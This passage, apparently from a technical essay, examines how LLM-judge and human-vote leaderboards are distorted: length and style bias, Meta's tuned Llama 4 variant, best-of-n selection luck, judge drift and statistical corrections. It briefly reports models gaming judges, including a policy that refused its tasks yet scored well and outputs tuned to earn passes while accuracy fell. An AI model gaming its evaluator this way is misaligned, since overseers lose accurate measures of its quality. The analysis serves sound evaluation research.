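Voters, like LLM judges, tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. LMSYS (2024) tried to separate this preference from the rest of a model's appeal by adding style to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *c* × (difference in length) + similar terms for headers, bold text and lists

The calculation can estimate *c* because the same model writes both long and short answers. If models win more often when their answers are longer, *c* will be positive, and the calculation attributes those extra wins to length instead of to the models. Arena reports that length had by far the largest effect.

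LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a coefficient of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers. If these are per standard deviation, as is usual when comparing coefficients, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer with one standard deviation more headers would win only 50.7%.

Suppose a wordy model beats a concise one in 56% of votes, and its answers are always longer by one standard deviation. Before adjusting for length, the wordy model leads by about 42 points. The length term accounts for about 41 of these, so the two models are almost level after the adjustment.

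LMArena later extended the method to adjust for emoji and for how positive an answer sounds. With all the adjustments applied, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more restrained style, rose noticeably. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

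AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard where a language model picks the better of two answers, also corrects for length by estimating how often the tested model would win if both answers were equally long. Even with such corrections, an answer with no real content can score highly if it is written to manipulate the judge.

These adjustments reduce the advantage of padding an answer, but they can also be unfair. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful detail, and the length term doesn't distinguish detail from padding. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since positive answers may also be better answers. An experiment that rewrote the same answers at different lengths would separate these effects more cleanly than a calculation from past votes. The adjustments also cover only the features someone has thought to measure, so a developer can still gain votes through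 others. They also don't penalize a confident, concise answer for being wrong.

### The Llama 4 variant

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused a dispute in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had submitted this version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to the LMArena leaderboard, where it ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta labelled it as experimental, but many people assumed it was the public release. The released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

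LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced by the blogger Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes (The Decoder, 2025). It also added the released model to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd according to a social media post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

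A fall from 2nd to 32nd shows how much a model can gain from being tuned for voters. The rankings measure only votes, so the experimental version may have been less accurate, or just as accurate and more pleasant to talk to. The clearer harm was to leaderboard readers, who took the experimental version's rating as evidence about a different model.

### Choosing among private variants

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers analysed about two million votes on 243 models. Many of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

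A provider that tests many variants and publishes only the best one is using best-of-*n* selection on whole models, so part of the winner's lead is luck. The size of that part can be estimated from the standard error of the ratings. Between evenly matched models, one extra rating point raises the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. The observed share of wins after *v* votes has a standard error of 50/√*v* percentage points, which is equivalent to about 347/√*v* rating points.

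The table uses this to estimate how far luck alone would raise the highest-scoring of several equally good variants above their true rating. The estimate ignores ties and uncertainty about the opponents' ratings.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
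| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Singh and colleagues claim much larger gains from their simulations, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena replies that Singh's team chose the spread of the simulated variants arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena adds that the gain disappears as new votes arrive for the published model.

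Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replies that this is ordinary statistical noise because the two confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, since each interval extends about 20 points either way. But noise of this size also lets a provider gain by publishing only the higher-rated copy.

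Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their intervals also overlap, so luck may explain some of the gap, but new votes will not remove any part that reflects a real difference. Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping providers find their best model is good. This assumes that voters prefer the better model. Meta evidently did not think the Maverick variant that voters liked was the best one for general release.

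### Data, retired models and new rules

Private testing also gives a provider more prompts from the site's visitors, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena disputes the 8.9% figure and puts the share for open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open, since the two categories together make up 38.6%.

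Singh and colleagues tested the value of such data by fine-tuning a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. This is what one would expect if the model had mainly learned to answer the kind of prompts used on the leaderboard.

Arena points out that Arena-Hard relies on an LLM judge, so the experiment involved no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the automatic and human rankings, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for one trained on the leaderboard's own data. Arena-Hard's judge also gave high marks to the policy that had learned to refuse its tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the automatic benchmark than about the human one.

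The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy for a few preferred companies, and found no private models from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Arena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Even if the policy is open to every provider, it can still mostly benefit companies with many variants to test.

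Singh and colleagues also report that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The rating of a model removed early depends on contests with older opponents and on the prompts people were writing at the time.

Arena responded with plans to mark retired models clearly and state that every provider may test several variants. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would label the published model's score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. A provider that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, although by the calculation above its best variant would have gained about 12 points from luck after each variant received 2,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score permanently, which would also show readers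 how many variants a provider had tested to get a high rank.

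## Measuring drift between a judge and the outcome

An LLM judge's error rates need checking on fresh data, as does the rating of a model that a provider picked from many variants. Error rates measured before a round of selection or training may not hold for the outputs that come afterwards. *Drift* is a change in how the judge's score relates to the outcome, so measuring it requires labels from more than one point in time.

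### Three sources of drift

Suppose a judge mostly agreed with human reviewers in January but often disagrees with them in June. The outputs may have changed, perhaps because the developer optimised them against the judge's score. The judge may have changed because a vendor updated the model or someone edited the prompt. Or the reviewers may have changed their minds about what a good output is.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) call a change in reviewers' standards *criteria drift*. Their tool, EvalGen, drafts criteria, asks people to grade some outputs, and selects the automatic checks that best match those grades. They found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps people work out their criteria. For example, after reading several contract summaries that omit the renewal date, a reviewer may decide that the date is essential, which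 makes the reviewer's earlier labels out of date.

Each source of drift has its own test.

| Possible change | Test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Label a random sample of new outputs and compare the judge's error rates with the old ones | Judge and criteria |
| Judge | Rescore a frozen set of labelled outputs with the current judge | Outputs and labels |
| Criteria | Ask the same reviewers to relabel old outputs without seeing their earlier labels | Outputs and reviewers |

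Rescoring is the easiest test to run because it needs no new labels. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes an incident where it would have helped. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to monitor its products. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the judge of factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team then had to spend time confirming that the products had not got worse. Rescoring a frozen set of answers would have shown much the same fall, even though those answers had not changed.

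One rescoring may not be enough, because a judge can give the same text different scores on different runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found this variation large enough to make some ratings almost arbitrary. A developer therefore needs several runs made before a suspected change to know how much scores normally vary.

Microsoft advises developers not to change a judge's prompt during an experiment once they have calibrated it. This removes one cause of drift, but the judge will still apply the old criteria if the reviewers change theirs. Developers who then update the prompt can use it to rescore earlier outputs, so that those scores are comparable with new ones.

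### A pass rate that rises while accuracy falls

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers, 60% of fluent wrong answers and 20% of plain wrong answers. Training lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 50% and raises the fluent share of its wrong answers from 25% to 100%. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| | Before training | Passed | After training | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
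| Correct | 600 | 540 | 500 | 450 |
| Wrong and fluent | 100 | 60 | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong and plain | 300 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 | 1,000 | 750 |

The pass rate rises from 66% to 75%, although the model has got worse. The false-pass rate doubles from 0.30 (120 of 400) to 0.60 (300 of 500). Rescoring a frozen set of answers would not reveal this, because the judge treats each type of answer as it did before, so the developer has to label new answers.

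Error rates can also be used to estimate accuracy from the pass rate. The judge passes some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

pass rate = accuracy × true-pass rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-pass rate

where the true-pass rate is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

With the old error rates, the estimated share of correct answers after training is (0.75 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 75%. With fresh error rates, it is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or 50%, which is the true share. The old rates leave the 75% pass rate uncorrected because, if 75% of answers were correct, they would produce equal numbers of false passes and false fails.

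### Correcting an average with labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They estimate the two error rates from a set of human-labelled answers, and their confidence interval for the accuracy allows for uncertainty in both this set and the test set. In simulations with the worked example's error rates from before training, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the raw pass rate almost never did.

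The correction becomes imprecise when a judge barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. If the test set is very large, the standard error is approximately

√[(1 − *a*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *a*² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)

where *a* is the accuracy, *t* the true-pass rate, *f* the false-pass rate, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled set. With 100 of each, the standard error in the worked example is 4.3 percentage points before training and 9.6 after. Labelling 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would give about 3.5 points both times.

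Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to improve on the same number of human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

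*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine a few labels with many verdicts. It starts with the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and adjusts it by the judge's average error in a labelled sample:

accuracy = pass rate on all outputs + (accuracy in sample − pass rate in sample)

Suppose the judge passes 75% of 10,000 new answers. In a random sample of 200 of those answers, people find 100 correct and the judge passes 150. The estimated share of correct answers among the 10,000 is 0.75 + (0.50 − 0.75), or 50%.

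Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the sample as in the outputs under evaluation. Rogan and Gladen's correction assumes only that the true-pass and false-pass rates are the same, so the accuracy can differ. If accuracy fell to 50% with no change in the error rates, the judge would pass 60% of outputs. Rogan and Gladen's correction with the old rates would correctly give 50%, while prediction-powered inference with an old sample would give 54%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason.

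Optimising against a judge tends to change the judge's error rates. In the worked example, both methods fail with old labels, giving 75% and 69%. Recording how fluent each answer was could help, because the false-pass rate among fluent answers stayed at 0.60. However, this works only for features the developer thought to record.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

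accuracy = accuracy in sample + *λ* × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate in sample)

The method chooses *λ* to minimise the variance. A *λ* of 1 gives the original method and a *λ* of 0 ignores the judge. In the worked example, using the judge before training makes 200 labels as informative as about 325 would be without it. After training, the pass rate is higher, but using the judge makes 200 labels only as informative as about 227.

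Labels are expensive, so developers may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse those rates for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The study uses Youden's *J*, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate, which is also the denominator in the correction. *J* is 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

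Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. A preference for its own family might explain part of Gemma 4's gap, but not Mistral's. Using one model's error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the wrong one was ahead. In the worked example, the old error rates similarly turn a 10-point fall into a 15-point rise.

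On mathematics questions, the two models' *J* values were close enough that chance could explain the difference. Fiedler treats this as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates, since a small sample can miss a real difference. Checking it also requires labels for both models, so sharing the rates saves less labeling.

### How many failures to label

RubricForge passed six of 52 failures and the generic judge nine. To tell false-pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart using separate samples, the number of failures needed for each judge is about

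*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For 9/52 and 6/52, *n* is about 580, which requires roughly 690 transcripts per judge at the failure rate in that test.

Having both judges score the same transcripts can reduce this number, because only their disagreements affect the comparison. If they disagree on 5.8% of failures and the same judge is always right, as in the RubricForge test, about 135 failures are enough. If they disagree on 15% with the same net difference, the number rises to about 350. If the judges' mistakes are independent, sharing transcripts barely reduces the number.

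Detecting a large change takes far fewer labels. About 40 failures from before training and 40 from after it would be enough to detect the rise from 0.30 to 0.60 in the worked example. To find that many failures, reviewers would have to label about 100 random answers from before training and 80 from after it.

Evaluators could also label only the answers that the judge passed. The share of wrong answers among these rises from 18% to 40%, and labeling about 65 from each period would be enough to detect the change. This would require less labeling, but it would not show how many correct answers the judge fails.

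These calculations treat human labels as correct, although people often disagree. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology in which the usual three to five raters per item were often too few. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item, but when the standard was the majority's verdict, labeling many items with a few raters each worked better. A developer measuring a false-pass rate usually needs only the majority's verdict, unless the outcome is a matter of taste.

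### Choosing between answers to one prompt

A judge can be good at estimating averages and still choose badly between individual answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47, a level many developers would consider acceptable.

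Landesberg then measured how much the judge's choices helped:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best answer − random choice)

Each term is an average reference score. Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain. This method picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The overall correlation of 0.47 was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model, and a judge that scores answers to those prompts higher will have a higher correlation without being any better at choosing between answers to the same prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between answers to the same prompt made up only 26% of the variance in the judge's scores and 19% in the reference scores, so they contributed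 about 0.06 of the 0.47.

GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge rates them all equally, the choice is random, and the expected reference score of the chosen answer is 0.74.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of those pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which made both methods look better. When Landesberg compared all the pairs among four answers and accounted for the cost, pairwise judging did worse than single scores, so it is worth testing for a particular use but isn't a general solution.

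Across five judges, recalibrating the scores without changing the order of the answers raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged. Rogan and Gladen's correction has the same limit because it adjusts an average without identifying which answers are wrong.

The choice of test answers also affects the correlation and recovery. Including a deliberately bad answer for each prompt raised the correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. In a small pilot with 24 prompts, where all the answers came from one model as in ordinary best-of-*n* sampling, the correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%.

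Some judges did much better in the main setting. On 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%. However, Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project as given, and those scores are only proxies for quality. The study also covers only one round of selection with a fixed judge. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt too, so within-prompt correlation is probably the more relevant measure for training, but Landesberg did not test this.

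### When false alarms cost more

Quinn and colleagues treated false passes as the worse error, but MagicSchool's problem was false failures. When one of its judges fails an output, an analyst may have to investigate whether the product needs changing. Over six months, the judges failed 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations. A second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of these failures, and analysts spent their time on false alarms.

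Even an accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms when bad outputs are rare. If 10 of 10,000 outputs are bad and the judge catches all 10 but also fails 1% of the good ones, about 100 of its 110 alarms will be false.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes to 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure. They chose a model for each judge separately. They reran most judges up to five times and alerted an analyst only if every run failed the output. They softened most of the rubrics. For example, the old rubric for sycophancy failed a response if it had three phrases of excessive praise close together. The new one also requires the praise to be unmistakably excessive and to dominate the response.

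With the new judges, alarms on 2,482 synthetic test cases fell from 4,002 to 88. Reviewers confirmed 43 of them, up from 24, so the confirmed share rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. To check that the new judges still caught serious failures, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 unmistakable ones, and the judges caught them all.

This is good evidence that the changes reduced false alarms, but the exact figures are less certain. The team used the same test cases to choose the settings and to report the results, and it audited the old alarms partly by fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The paper also classes the 20 remaining alarms about incomplete answers as false in its main text but as real in an appendix. Counting them as real would make the share 72%.

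The evidence about missed failures is much weaker. Some judges had only 12 severe cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Reviewers checked the outputs that the judges failed but not the ones the judges passed, so the false-pass rate is unknown. Requiring a unanimous vote to fail an output probably raised that rate. If each of five independent runs has a 90% chance of failing a moderately bad output, all five will fail it only 59% of the time.

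Rohlfs and colleagues accept this drawback because their system only guides later product changes, while separate safeguards protect users in real time. Training a model against the same judges would be risky because, under their rubrics, they pass anything debatable, and a fluent failure is likely to be debatable.

### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the guidance recommends that developers have the judge score the same output several times, compare its verdicts with experts' using a measure that corrects for chance, and use more than one judge.

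Scoring the same answer several times can expose an ambiguous rubric, since large swings in the score suggest that the rubric can be read in more than one way. But consistent scores don't show that a judge is accurate, because it could pass the same fluent wrong answer every time.

Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the test answers are good. If 95% of answers are correct, a judge that passes everything will agree with experts on 95% of them, but its kappa will be zero. In the worked example, kappa falls from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after. The developer would see this fall only by repeating the comparison on new answers, because a frozen set of answers would still give 0.62.

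Google suggests giving each criterion its own judge, so that polished writing is less likely to raise the score for factual accuracy. It also recommends running at least two models on the same output and comparing their scores. Google says this can reveal deterioration without immediate human review. The comparison works only if the models make different mistakes, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment the gold judge and GPT-4.1 did not.

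### Warning signs that need no labels

Rising length is the easiest warning sign to monitor, but its meaning depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Style preferences, usually for formatted text over plain prose, were often much stronger. A developer could measure which features a judge favours by showing it pairs of answers with the same content, then watch whether those features become more common.

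Such a change is only a reason to look more closely. A stable or falling length doesn't rule out drift either, since Pham and colleagues' policy earned a higher reward with much shorter answers.

Exposure is Lyu and colleagues' estimate of how many undeserved rewards a known flaw will lead to. It also needs no new human labels, but it misses tricks that nobody has listed.

Growing disagreement between judges may mean that the outputs have changed in a way that makes at least one judge unreliable. Agreement is harder to interpret. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If the errors of three judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.15 independent judges would. But judges' scores may also be correlated because the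 judges are all right, and without labels a developer cannot distinguish this from a shared mistake.

In AICET's test of feedback on Python programs, a majority vote of the 14 judges reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback if at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. A statistical correction fitted to human labels for five models reduced it to 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of labelling. The four-judge rule needs no labels to apply, but a developer would need some to know that four was the right number.

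Disagreement can also help a developer decide what to label. Landesberg tested whether variation between repeated runs of a judge could identify the prompts where a trusted label would most improve the choice of answer. Choosing prompts this way achieved 26% of the benefit of perfect targeting, which is weak but better than choosing them by the gap between the top scores. A developer who labels the disputed outputs should also label a random sample, because the disputed outputs alone would miss errors the judge makes consistently and give a distorted estimate of its error rates.
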